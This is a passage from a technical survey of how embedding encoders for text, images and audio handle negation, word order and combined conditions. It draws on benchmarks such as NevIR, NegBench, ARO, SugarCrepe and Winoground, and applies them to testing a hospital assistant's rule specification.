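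Random guessing scores 33.3% on this test. Cao found that all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used older encoder, scored 31.3%. Eight newer general-purpose encoders averaged 58.6%. One of them, gte-large-en-v1.5, is the encoder in Text-to-LoRA and scored 53.6%. The encoder gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which is built on a language model with seven billion parameters, scored 81.8%.

Cao also ran a simpler test, in which the encoder had to place a sentence closer to a good paraphrase than to its own negation. The same eight encoders succeeded in 77.3% of cases on average, and gte-large-en-v1.5 in 74.6%. In one failure, gte-large-en-v1.5 gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.86 to a paraphrase and 0.95 to its negation. With looser paraphrases, which people had rated as roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

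A good score on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The encoder gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct reached 81.8% on SemAntoNeg but passed only 19.0% of NevIR pairs, probably because the tests are designed differently. In SemAntoNeg, the encoder has to pick the one correct choice among short sentences. In NevIR, it has to change how it ranks passages between two queries, and the passages are longer, so the negation is a smaller part of the text. A behavioral specification is often as long as a NevIR passage, so a developer shouldn't rely on a SemAntoNeg score alone.

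### Pictures

The failure to handle negation is easy to see in dual encoders for images and text. When Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar (2026) gave CLIP the query "An image of a dog not on a beach", the top five results all showed a beach.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, which tests how well models handle negation with about 79,000 examples. One task adds a true denial to an ordinary caption, such as "There is no dog in the image", and has the model find the matching picture. On COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, CLIP ranked the right picture in its top five for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones. The drop was larger with generated pictures that came in pairs, identical except that one contained a certain object. On these, the score of NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained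 to be more sensitive to word order, fell by 23 percentage points.

In the other task, the model chooses the correct description of a picture from four options, so guessing scores 25%. Most models did no better or only slightly better than that, and the highest score was 39%. Larger versions of CLIP, with up to 632 million parameters in the image encoder, did not improve on the smallest.

The average combines very different scores for different types of question. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer stated what was present, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. If a photograph shows a dog and no cat, a model that ignores "not" prefers the false sentence "This image does not include a dog" to the true sentence "This image does not include a cat", because the picture contains a dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models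 often chose false sentences of this kind. They call the tendency to ignore negation words affirmation bias.

Two models trained on biomedical images had the same weakness. Their performance fell by 15.8% and 33.2% when they had to choose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity" instead of between two named conditions.

Alhamoud and colleagues also compared CLIP's text encoder with a sentence encoder trained only on text. They embedded 24 affirmative and 24 negated phrasings for each of several objects and plotted the main directions in which the embeddings varied. CLIP's embeddings of affirmative and negated captions overlapped, but the sentence encoder separated them clearly. That is encouraging for systems that use a sentence encoder, though the captions differed in little besides the object, the phrasing and the negation. Full specifications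 differ in many more ways, so negation may account for a smaller share of the variation between their embeddings.

### Sounds

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, built similar tests for models that match recordings with captions. The best known of these models is CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP. On AudioCaps, a collection of captioned recordings, eight models ranked the right recording first for an average of 34.1% of ordinary captions. The average fell to 26.1% when the caption also named a sound that was absent, as in "with no human speech". On a second collection, Clotho, it fell from 16.1% to 14.4%.

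In multiple-choice questions about AudioCaps, the models were right 67% to 85% of the time when the correct answer described what was present, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when it described what was absent. WAVE-7B, a 2025 model built on a multimodal language model, scored 0.9% on the questions about absence, so a newer and more capable base did not solve the problem.

Kuan and Lee then examined the text embeddings of five versions of CLAP directly. Each of their 1,000 items described two sounds as present and a third as either present or absent. Changing "with" to "with no" moved the embedding only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds with another. The 31% shift in *Similarity Is Not Logic* is measured differently, relative to the embedding's length.

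To put the similarity between the two versions on a meaningful scale, they compared it with the negated query's similarity to an unrelated query and to a paraphrase of itself:

affinity = (similarity to the affirmative version − similarity to an unrelated query) / (similarity to a paraphrase − similarity to an unrelated query)

A value of 0 means the affirmative version is as distant as an unrelated query, and 1 means it is as close as a paraphrase. The average was 1.07, so these encoders placed "with thunder" at least as close to "with no thunder" as they placed a paraphrase of "with no thunder".

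The encoders were also poor at tracking which sound the negation applied to. When a query kept the same sounds but negated a different one, its similarity to the original was 0.70, compared with 0.58 when one sound was replaced. The original's similarity to a list of the sounds, without "no" or any other function words, was 0.82. An encoder like this might barely distinguish "Explain medicines but do not recommend doses" from "Recommend doses but do not explain medicines".

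Each item had two recordings that differed only in whether they contained the third sound. The affirmative query favored the recording with that sound by 0.072. The negated query should have favored the other recording, but it still favored the one with the sound, by 0.018. In the terms used for NevIR, b is 0.045 and s is 0.027, so the negation weakened the preference but did not reverse it. A prohibition can therefore act like a weaker request for what it forbids, which fits the experiment with MANCELLE-3B in which a negated description steered the model toward the concept.

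### Do these scores measure negation?

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging negation by retrieval scores. A benchmark typically labels one picture as correct for each query, but many pictures may fit "a clean, empty kitchen with no person in sight", and a model that finds one of the others gets no credit. Scores can also hide a model's failure to tell negated captions apart. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions, gives nearly the same embedding to all negated captions, regardless of what is negated, and sometimes returns pictures unrelated to the query.

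They therefore had a separate vision-language model check whether the top picture for each NegBench query fitted the rest of the query and, if so, whether it contained the excluded object. The last column shows the share of fitting pictures that contained the excluded object.

| Model | Fitted the rest of the query | Also lacked the excluded object | Share of fitting pictures that lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
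| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| ConCLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP trained on NegBench's negated captions | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

CLIP's top picture was acceptable for 40.3% of queries, although it was the labeled one for only 24%, so the objection that labels understate performance is correct. The last column shows that NegCLIP's lead has little to do with negation. NegCLIP finds more pictures that fit the rest of the query, but those pictures are about as likely as CLIP's to contain the excluded object.

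A rate of 85% doesn't show that CLIP understands negation, because a model that ignores a negation can still satisfy it by chance. For example, one query asks for a man doing a trick at a skate park with no handbag visible, but few pictures of skate parks contain a handbag. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a test for image generators, makes the same point.

The objection most weakens the evidence from the drops in retrieval, including the fall from 34.1% to 26.1% on AudioCaps. Some recordings ranked above the labeled one may also have fitted the query, and the longer query may have been harder for reasons other than negation. The objection affects the multiple-choice results much less, because each question has a fixed set of options and the same models did well when the answer was affirmative. It affects the results for matched recordings even less, because Kuan and Lee knew exactly which sounds each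 recording contained, and their 30% figure doesn't involve retrieval.

Low scores on NevIR and SemAntoNeg also remain valid, since both tests offer a fixed set of texts. High scores are harder to interpret. An encoder that gave every negated text the same embedding would match each negated query with the negated passage, and could pass NevIR without representing what either was about. A good NevIR score therefore means little unless the encoder also does well on ordinary search.

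The remaining evidence counts more against similarity as a readout than against the encoders themselves. Sammani and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell negated captions from the originals using activations inside CLIP's text encoder.

### Which wordings are harder

A developer can express the same prohibition in several ways, and encoders don't handle them equally well. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, sort negation into types according to how a text expresses it. Here are the types with examples that the hospital might use:

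| Type | Typical cues | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential | no, not, none | Do not recommend doses. |
| Affixal | un-, non-, -less, -free | Flag unsafe combinations of medicines. |
| Implicit | refuse, avoid, deny | Avoid recommending doses. |
| Exceptor | besides, other | Discuss anything besides doses. |
| Quantifier | all, some, combined with a denial | Some questions do not need a doctor. |
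| Contrasting | fast and slow, north and south | Be brief (as opposed to lengthy). |

A language model labeled the 225 pairs in NevIR's validation set, classing 79 as sentential negation, 54 as affixal and 44 as implicit. All the models tested did better on sentential negation than on the other two types. "Do not recommend doses" may therefore be safer wording than "Avoid recommending doses". But the groups are small, and the pairs also differ in subject and difficulty, so this is only weak evidence about any particular rule.

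Petcu and colleagues also generated about 1,500 new items covering every type. All the dual encoders except Sentence-T5 did poorly on every type. Sentence-T5 was trained on sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. This may explain its better result, because such data include nearly identical sentences with opposite meanings, which ordinary contrastive training lacks.

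Exceptors were significantly harder than every other type. Some of that difficulty may come from the items themselves. Petcu and colleagues report that people reached a pairwise accuracy of only about 66% on the generated data, and that quality checkers disagreed most about exceptors. Even so, the finding helps explain why training on NevIR did not carry over to ExcluIR. More than 81% of ExcluIR's items are exclusions, a type that is rare in NevIR.

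Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, partly answer whether encoders handle affixal negation ("unsafe") better than single-word negation ("not safe"). They tested language models on questions about passages that contain a negation. RoBERTa-large answered 51.3% correctly when the cue was an affix and 57.2% when it was a single word. Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters scored 56.4% and 60.5%, so affixes were somewhat harder for both models. BERT-large scored about 47% on both types. Tan and Blanco also found that extra training on affixal cues usually helped more than extra training on single words.

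Those experiments measured answers to questions, not distances between embeddings. An encoder could learn a separate vector for "unsafe", which would be easier than combining "not" and "safe". But like other opposites, "unsafe" and "safe" may lie close together. A developer can check which effect is stronger in a given encoder by comparing its embeddings of "safe", "unsafe" and "not safe".

*Similarity Is Not Logic* reports that four negating phrasings differed in how strongly they signaled negation in a dual encoder for images and text. "Not a" scored 0.65, "without a" 0.59, "lacking a" 0.55 and "no" 0.53. Rules often use "no", the weakest of the four, as in "No dose recommendations". The phrases tested each named a single concept, so the ranking may not hold for whole sentences.

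The taxonomy has no branch for "unless", and none of these tests isolates it. Yet the word is common in rules, such as "Do not recommend doses unless the doctor has approved them". This rule combines a prohibition with a condition that lifts it, and an encoder can miss either. If it misses the condition, the rule becomes a total ban on recommending doses. If it misses the "not", the rule becomes "Recommend doses unless the doctor has approved them", which makes approval a reason to withhold a recommendation. A developer who uses "unless" rules needs minimal pairs written for those rules.

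Double negation is just as natural in rules. "Do not withhold overdose warnings" combines "not" with the implicit negative "withhold", so it requires the assistant to give warnings. An encoder that ignores "not" will place the rule close to "Withhold overdose warnings". This misreading would make the assistant hold back safety information rather than release something forbidden. SemAntoNeg is the closest published test of double negation, and the best-scoring encoder on it got nearly one item in five wrong.

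Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models* introduces a human-verified test in seven languages, including Arabic, Russian and Tagalog, because languages mark negation with different word forms and in different positions. In some, negation is attached to a neighboring word rather than being a separate word like "not". A hospital that writes its specification in Arabic can't assume that an encoder's English scores apply.

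## Checking word order: who does what to whom

An encoder that handles "not" correctly can still fail to represent who acts on whom. The idea that encoders treat a text as a bag of words became popular through ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built it in 2022 to test models that match images with captions.

### The ARO benchmark

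The relation test has 23,937 cases. Each consists of a photograph, a correct caption such as "the dog is behind the tree", and the same caption with the two nouns swapped. The attribution test has 28,748 cases and swaps properties instead, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". A model passes a case if it scores the correct caption higher, so random guessing passes 50% of cases. In the order tests, a model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

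CLIP scored 62% on attribution. It averaged 56% on spatial relations such as "behind" and 61% on verb relations such as "eating". BLIP, a later model, reached 88% on attribution but only 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verb relations. Flava scored 73% on attribution and 25% on relations, so it usually gave a higher score to the caption with the roles reversed. Some of these models were therefore better at matching properties to objects than at tracking who does what to whom.

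The experiment with shuffled captions showed that ordinary image search had hidden this problem. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cut each picture into nine patches and rearranged them, most models still found nearly as many matches.

Contrastive training has the same blind spot, because a batch seldom contains two captions made of the same words. Suppose that it does contain a copy of one caption with its nouns swapped. An encoder that discards order must give both versions the same similarity s to the picture, so even if every other candidate scores far lower, the loss for that picture cannot fall below

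−log [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + exp(s/τ)) ] = log 2 ≈ 0.69

Only attention to order can reduce it further, which is why Yuksekgonul and colleagues added swapped captions to the training of NegCLIP.

### Wrong captions that sound wrong

ARO's scores describe models from 2022 or earlier, and within a year another group had found a flaw in the test: wrong captions such as "the grass is eating the horse" can be rejected without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters by giving only the captions from ARO and similar benchmarks to two text-only models, one that estimates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, choosing the caption that one of these models rated higher beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

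A model could therefore do well on these benchmarks by learning which sentences sound natural. Training on swapped captions could teach exactly that, and NegCLIP's gains were in fact much smaller once Hsieh and colleagues had removed the shortcut. They did this in three steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrote correct captions into wrong ones that were still fluent and sensible. "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" became "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman".
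2. People removed any rewritten caption that still fitted the picture.
3. For each remaining pair, the researchers subtracted the wrong caption's plausibility score from the correct caption's, and did the same for grammar. They then discarded pairs until positive and negative differences balanced. If 30 pairs favored the correct caption by a certain amount and 12 favored the wrong one by the same amount, they kept 12 of each.

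The two text-only models then scored about 50%, as intended. CLIP still had trouble when the wrong caption swapped two objects. Its 17 versions scored between 51% and 67%, while people scored 99%. The largest version, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 62%, and a standard version with 151 million scored 61%. The best versions were far better at recognizing which objects a caption mentioned, scoring about 97% when the wrong caption contained a new object instead.

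The objection still applies to SugarCrepe. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* and trained a caption generator that could judge how likely a caption was without seeing the picture. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for CLIP, and even on swapped objects it scored 74.4% to CLIP's 61.4%. Balancing the pairs had removed only the clues that the two filtering models could detect, and a different text-only model, flan-t5-xl, still averaged 79.5%.

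A high score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model understands word order. CLIP's low scores are stronger evidence that it does not, because a shortcut makes a test easier and CLIP still did little better than guessing. The shortcut also helps less on ARO's spatial cases, since "the tree is behind the dog" is as sensible as the reverse. CLIP scored only 56% on these cases.

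Udandarao and colleagues recommend scoring several captions and pictures together, as *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) already did. It has 400 items written by hand, each with two pictures and two captions made of the same words. In one item, the captions describe a lightbulb surrounding some plants and some plants surrounding a lightbulb. A model has to choose the right caption for both pictures, so a model that always prefers the more natural sentence gets one picture wrong and fails the item.

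The strictest score also requires the right picture for both captions, so both correct pairings must score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores achieve this one time in six, or 16.7%. People reached 85.5% and CLIP 8.0%, and none of the other models tested beat chance. The test doesn't measure word order alone. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text. The scores are also from 2022 and are weak evidence about current models that process a picture and its caption together.

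### Comparing sentences with sentences

When a model fails to match a caption with a picture, either the image encoder or the text encoder may be at fault. A behavioral specification involves no picture, so tests that compare one text with another are more relevant to it.

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, added a paraphrase to the SugarCrepe items whose wrong caption swaps or replaces something. Each of these items then had two correct captions in different words, P₁ and P₂, and a wrong caption N that closely resembles P₁. A text encoder passes if

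cos(P₁, P₂) > cos(N, P₂) and cos(P₁, P₂) > cos(N, P₁)

One of three similarities has to be the highest, so random scores would pass a third of the items.

| Text encoder | Two objects swapped | Two properties swapped | One object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text encoder | 19.7% | 33.0% | 83.7% |
| BGE-small-en-v1.5 | 15.5% | 24.0% | 94.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7b-instruct | 33.5% | 37.8% | 96.7% |
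| All-RoBERTa-large-v1 | 42.0% | 45.2% | 94.6% |
| Sentence-T5-xl | 47.4% | 49.3% | 91.0% |
| People | 96.7% | 93.3% | 97.0% |

The weakness therefore also affects encoders that weren't trained on pictures. Size alone doesn't explain it, since E5-Mistral has about seven billion parameters and Sentence-T5-xl a little over one billion. The set with swapped objects has only 245 items, so differences of a few points between encoders mean little, but every encoder scores far below people.

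A second study, *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), found a milder problem. It used one program to convert a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, swapped two nodes, and used another program to turn the graph back into a sentence. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" became "The tiger bites the snake". An encoder had to place the original closer to a true paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the swapped sentence. Across 29 encoders, the swapped sentence was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was in 20.8% of cases, compared with 29.2% for sentences with an added negation.

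This test is easier than SugarCrepe++ for several reasons. An encoder has to get only one comparison right, while SugarCrepe++ requires two. Li and colleagues also kept an altered sentence only if a separate model classified it as contradicting the original with over 90% confidence, which probably removed many subtle swaps. Some of the paraphrases also share most of their words with the original, which makes it easier for an encoder to place the two close together.

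Shared words make both studies harder to interpret, because swapping roles keeps every word while paraphrasing replaces many of them. If an encoder places the swapped sentence closer to the original than it places the paraphrase, it may be reacting to the paraphrase's new words rather than ignoring the change in roles. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) tests this explanation on decisions made by AI agents. A reversed decision and its original had about 72% of their combined distinct words in common, compared with about 6% for a faithful rewrite and its original. The reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite in all 180 cases when word overlap was not taken into account, but more in 29 of 36 comparisons when it was.

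The encoders did respond to meaning, but changes in vocabulary usually had a larger effect. A readout that relies on similarity alone can therefore still match a rule to a version with the roles swapped over a developer's faithful rewording, because the swapped version keeps the same words.

A fair test of role swaps also includes a sentence with the same words and meaning in a different order. For the hospital's rule "The assistant defers to the doctor", the test could include both the role swap "The doctor defers to the assistant" and the inversion "To the doctor the assistant defers". An encoder that represents roles should place the inversion closer to the original rule than the role swap, even though the inversion sounds odd.

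In *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT reorder sentences, some with the meaning intact and some with the relations changed, and rate how similar each result was to the original. For the changed relations, the rank correlation between the encoder's similarity scores and ChatGPT's ratings was 0.42 for Sentence-T5-XL, the best model, and 0.25 for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Correlations were lower for reorderings that preserved the meaning, but those are harder to interpret because such pairs all deserve similar ratings, which leaves little real variation for an encoder to match.

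Another experiment explains how encoders with this weakness could top the usual rankings. Zhang and colleagues swapped the relations in the second sentence of each pair in the training data for a standard similarity test, but kept the original human ratings. A Sentence-BERT model trained on this corrupted data scored 85.2 on the standard test, against 86.2 with the correct data. General leaderboards are a poor guide for the same reason. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the best small encoder on MTEB, a widely used leaderboard, finished in the lower half of the 29.

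Versions of Sentence-T5 came first in all three of these comparisons, and Sentence-T5 also did unusually well on negation. One possible reason is that it was trained on natural language inference data. Zhang and colleagues instead credit its training on varied questions and answers from the web. But one of their own results supports the first explanation, because SimCSE, trained only on inference data, outscored the OpenAI model on changed relations. Nobody has yet tested the two explanations by training otherwise identical encoders on each kind of data.

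These encoders date from 2024 or earlier. *ALEE* (2026) applies minimal pairs to newer ones, including EmbeddingGemma and the Qwen3 family. For the Qwen3 models, it prefixes the text with an instruction to represent every detail and avoid matching hard negatives. An encoder that accepts such instructions may respond differently to a swap without one, so a developer should test it with the exact prefix the finished system will use. The pooling method also matters. In the shuffling test from *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, the averaged vectors of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less than those of BERT.

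*Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models* (Sudevan, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses "syntax gap" to mean the failure to match a currency's name with its symbol and acronym, as with "US dollar", "$" and "USD", so its result has no bearing on word order.

Single similarity scores are also weak evidence. Introductions to the subject often quote a high cosine similarity for pairs such as "Cats chase mice" and "Mice chase cats", or "She ate dinner before watching the movie" and "She watched the movie before eating dinner". As with negation, such a score means little without the same encoder's score for a paraphrase to compare it with.

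Poor similarity scores also don't prove that an embedding has lost the roles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a model that rebuilds the embedding of a simple sentence from its words, each paired with its role as subject, verb or object. For ModernBERT and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the rebuilt embeddings accounted for at least 93% of the variance, even for pairings of noun and role that were absent from the fitting data. Much of that variance may reflect which nouns are present rather than their roles, so the figure alone doesn't show how clearly the embeddings distinguish the roles. But probes of CLIP's text embeddings also find information about binding.

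### Rules that depend on roles, order or scope

Three common kinds of rule change their meaning when a word or phrase changes place:

| Rule | Swapped partner | Closest benchmark item |
|---|---|---|
| The user may override the assistant. | The assistant may override the user. | Swapped nouns in ARO's relation test, SugarCrepe++ and *Sentence Smith* |
| Ask before deleting. | Delete before asking. | Winoground captions with two main predicates |
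| Only share data with staff. | Share only data with staff. | Winoground captions in which a phrase moves and modifies something else |

The override rule is the closest match to existing tests. The original and swapped versions contain the same words and both are sensible instructions, so an encoder can't separate them by how natural they sound. The swapped version gives the final say to the assistant instead of the user. If results on captions carry over, many encoders would place the rule closer to the swapped version than to a faithful rewording such as "People can overrule the AI's decisions".

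Reversing the two actions in "ask before deleting" means that the assistant deletes a file and then asks about it. Winoground gives some reason to expect encoders to have trouble with two actions. CLIP chose the right caption for both pictures in 35.3% of items with one main predicate but only 18.5% of items with two, although people did better on the items with two. The captions with two predicates also tend to be longer, which may explain part of CLIP's drop. But a photograph seldom shows which of two events came first, so benchmarks built from captions barely test the word "before".

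Word order can also differ from the order of events. "Before deleting, ask" means the same as the original rule but mentions deletion first. An encoder that only tracked which action came first in the sentence would get this version wrong. Zhang and colleagues constructed similar items with "because", where moving a clause to the front leaves the meaning unchanged. To check a rule like this, a developer needs both a reversal, whose embedding should be far from the rule's, and a reordering, whose embedding should be close to it.

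"Only share data with staff" is difficult because of scope, or which part of the sentence "only" restricts. The developer presumably means that nobody except staff may receive data. "Share only data with staff" limits what staff receive and leaves the assistant free to send data to anyone else. Winoground has a similar pair of captions, "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" and "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass". All ten people who judged the first caption accepted it for both pictures, so even people don't always get the intended meaning from the position of a phrase.

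People also find the rule about staff ambiguous, so its author should reword it before blaming the encoder. "Share data with staff and with nobody else" is clearer, but it relies on "nobody", a negation that the encoder may mishandle. An encoder could also drop "only" from the original rule, leaving "Share data with staff", which doesn't forbid sharing data with others.

None of the benchmarks above consists of rules. Their sentences mostly describe scenes or state facts, and they name everyone involved. A rule like "Defer to the doctor" doesn't mention the assistant, so the encoder has to infer who defers. The agent decisions in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* come closest to rules. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* lists reversals that include changes of scope and weakened modal verbs, such as "may" in place of "must", but not swapped roles. A developer has no published score for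 a rule about who may override whom, and has to test the encoder directly on the rule and its reversal.

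## Checking combined conditions: "and", "or", "except" and "neither"

Most specifications, like the hospital's, combine several conditions. An encoder can represent each of them well and still lose how they combine.

### What each operator demands

Let a and b measure, from 0 to 1, how far a reply has each of two properties, A and B. A reply must have both properties to satisfy "A and B", so the score should be the smaller of a and b. Either property is enough for "A or B", so that score should be the larger. "Except" and "neither" also require reversing a score, such as by replacing b with 1 − b.

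| Rule | Form | Correct score | a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be brief and formal. | A and B | min(a, b) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reply in English or Spanish. | A or B | max(a, b) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Discuss medicines except sedatives. | A but not B | min(a, 1 − b) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Give neither diagnoses nor doses. | Neither A nor B | min(1 − a, 1 − b) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Any of these, by averaging | | (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

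The average is the same in both columns. If the hospital accepts any reply that scores at least 0.5, averaging lets through a reply that is very brief (0.9) but hardly formal (0.1). Taking the minimum rejects it, as does multiplying the two scores, which gives 0.09 for this reply and 0.25 for the balanced one. *OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities of separate conditions.

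The more conditions a specification has, the less one broken condition lowers the average score. A reply that scores 0.9 on four conditions and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.74, so it ranks above a reply that scores 0.7 on all five, even if the fifth condition is the one about doses.

### Sorting pictures by what they contain

*Similarity Is Not Logic* reports experiments on whether a real dual encoder behaves like this average. The researchers used a small version of CLIP and photographs from COCO, whose labels list the objects in each picture. For any two concepts, such as "cat" and "dog", the labels divide the photographs into four groups: those with both objects, only the first, only the second, or neither. The researchers compared the groups' average similarity to a query.

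For "A and B", the group with both objects came first for only 60% of concept pairs. For "neither A nor B", the group with neither object never came first, and pictures with both objects tended to score higher. Poor object recognition doesn't explain these results, because CLIP scored a picture with a given object above one without it 88% of the time.

The 60% may look odd, since an average should also be high for pictures that contain both objects. A likely explanation is that an object often fills more of the picture when it is alone. Suppose a close-up of a dog has a similarity of 0.32 to "dog" and 0.18 to "cat", while a street scene with a small dog and a small cat has 0.24 to each. The close-up averages 0.25 and the street scene 0.24, so the close-up ranks higher even though it contains no cat.

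A second experiment changed one part of a query and measured how much the ranking of the pictures changed. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same.

| Change to the query | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Trivial rewording | 0.95 |
| "And" swapped with "or" | 0.94 |
| One concept replaced | 0.47 |
| Unrelated query | 0.27 |

Swapping the operator therefore had about as little effect as rewording the query. A figure caption in the paper also gives 0.64 for a replaced concept, but both values are far below 0.94.

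This insensitivity often does no harm when a prompt uses "or", because a picture with both objects also satisfies it. It matters when a system has to tell "and" from "or". In one test, CLIP had to choose between "car or bicycle" and "car and bicycle" for pictures with only one of the two objects. It chose correctly 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 51% when the two captions grouped three concepts differently, as in "(A and B) or C" and "(A or B) and C".

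Checking only the top results can hide all this. For "cat and dog", all of the top ten pictures contained both animals, yet pictures with both outscored pictures missing at least one only 85% of the time. For "car and cow", the figure was 92%, but five of the top ten pictures lacked one of the objects. For "carrot and orange", all ten lacked one. A developer who tries two or three combined rules and likes the results has learned little about whether the next one will work.

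The scores for "A and B" correlated at 0.82 with the average of the two single-concept scores and at 0.74 with the smaller score. This difference is modest, partly because the average and the smaller score usually rise together. The result for "neither" is stronger evidence. Its score should fall as either object becomes more visible, but it rose with the average of the two single-concept scores.

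Real encoders don't follow the average exactly. *NSFL* (Vexler, Idan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from BLIP, another model for images and text. One picture had a similarity of 0.35 to "dog", 0.20 to "giraffe" and 0.27 to "dog and giraffe", almost exactly halfway. But another picture scored 0.35 for "dog", 0.30 for "man" and 0.44 for "dog and man", higher than either. The first picture scored 0.26 for "dog but not giraffe", so changing "and" to "but not" lowered its score by only 0.01.

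### Splitting a query into concepts and a remainder

The average could arise because the encoder discards the operator or because the operator's effect on the score is too weak. To separate these explanations, *Similarity Is Not Logic* splits the embedding t of a combined query into two parts. Let t_A and t_B be the embeddings of "a cat" and "a dog". The first part is the combination of t_A and t_B that comes closest to t, and the second is whatever remains:

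t = α t_A + ω t_B + t_⊥

The remainder t_⊥, called the residual, is at right angles to both t_A and t_B. Taking the dot product of the equation with each of them therefore removes the residual and leaves two equations for the two weights. If all the embeddings have length 1 and c is the similarity between t_A and t_B, the solution is

α = (t · t_A − c t · t_B) / (1 − c²)

with A and B exchanged for ω. For example, if c is 0.6 and the query has a similarity of 0.8 to each concept, both weights are (0.8 − 0.48) / 0.64 = 0.5.

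The score of a picture with embedding v then splits in the same way:

v · t = α s_A + ω s_B + v · t_⊥

Here s_A and s_B are the picture's scores for the single concepts. When both weights are 0.5, the first two terms equal the average of these scores, so any effect of the operator must be in the residual. Across 3,081 pairs of concepts, the first concept's share of the total weight was about 0.52 for "and", 0.53 for "or", 0.51 for "neither" and 0.59 for "A but not B". In the last case, the excluded concept still had about 70% as much weight as the wanted one, and matching it raised a picture's score.

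Whether the residual can correct this depends on two quantities. The first is its gain, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the residual:

G = Var(v · t_⊥) / [Var(α s_A + ω s_B) + Var(v · t_⊥)]

When the gain is low, the residual seldom changes which of two pictures ranks higher. If both parts of the score vary independently and follow a normal distribution, it reverses the order in this share of cases:

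P = 1/2 − (1/π) arcsin √(1 − G)

A gain of 0.1 reverses about 10% of pairs. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the two parts were moderately correlated in the real data.

The second quantity is alignment, the probability that the residual alone scores a picture that satisfies the query above one that violates it. An alignment of 50% is chance. The researchers could raise the gain artificially by multiplying the residual by a factor λ:

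t_λ = α t_A + ω t_B + λ t_⊥

With λ = 1 this is the original query. As λ grows, the residual dominates and the accuracy of the ranking approaches the alignment.

For "not A", the original query ranked a picture without the object above one with it only 12% of the time. The residual's alignment was 68%, so it pointed the right way but was too weak. Amplifying it raised the accuracy to about 66%. For "and" and "or", the residual also pointed the right way, but amplifying it added little because the original scores were already 73% to 86%.

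For "neither A nor B" the alignment was only 17%. Amplifying the residual left the ranking inverted because it strengthened a signal that pointed the wrong way. The residual's average score was 0.063 for pictures with both objects and 0.004 for pictures with neither. It appears to reflect the prominence of the concepts, whether the query includes or excludes them. Rewording the query as "not A and not B" barely changed the alignment, so a hospital may gain nothing by splitting "neither diagnoses nor doses" into two denials in one sentence.

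An alignment of 17% is still informative, because it is as far from chance as 83%. A readout could use this signal by learning to give it a negative weight, if it could also recognize a "neither" query. The residuals of different "neither" queries did point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Plain similarity can't apply a negative weight, so the paper proposes scoring each concept separately and applying the operators outside the encoder.

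These measurements come from one small CLIP model and queries about one or two visible objects. Vexler and colleagues provide some evidence about text encoders from tests that included several of them. They found that adding a negated concept to a query moved scores in the same direction as adding the concept itself in 69% to 78% of cases.

### Searching text with set operations

*QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) is a similar test for text search. Its 3,357 queries combine Wikipedia categories through intersection ("and"), union ("or") and difference ("but not"). Crowdworkers paraphrased the queries and checked that they sounded natural. The systems tested often struggled, particularly with conjunction and negation.

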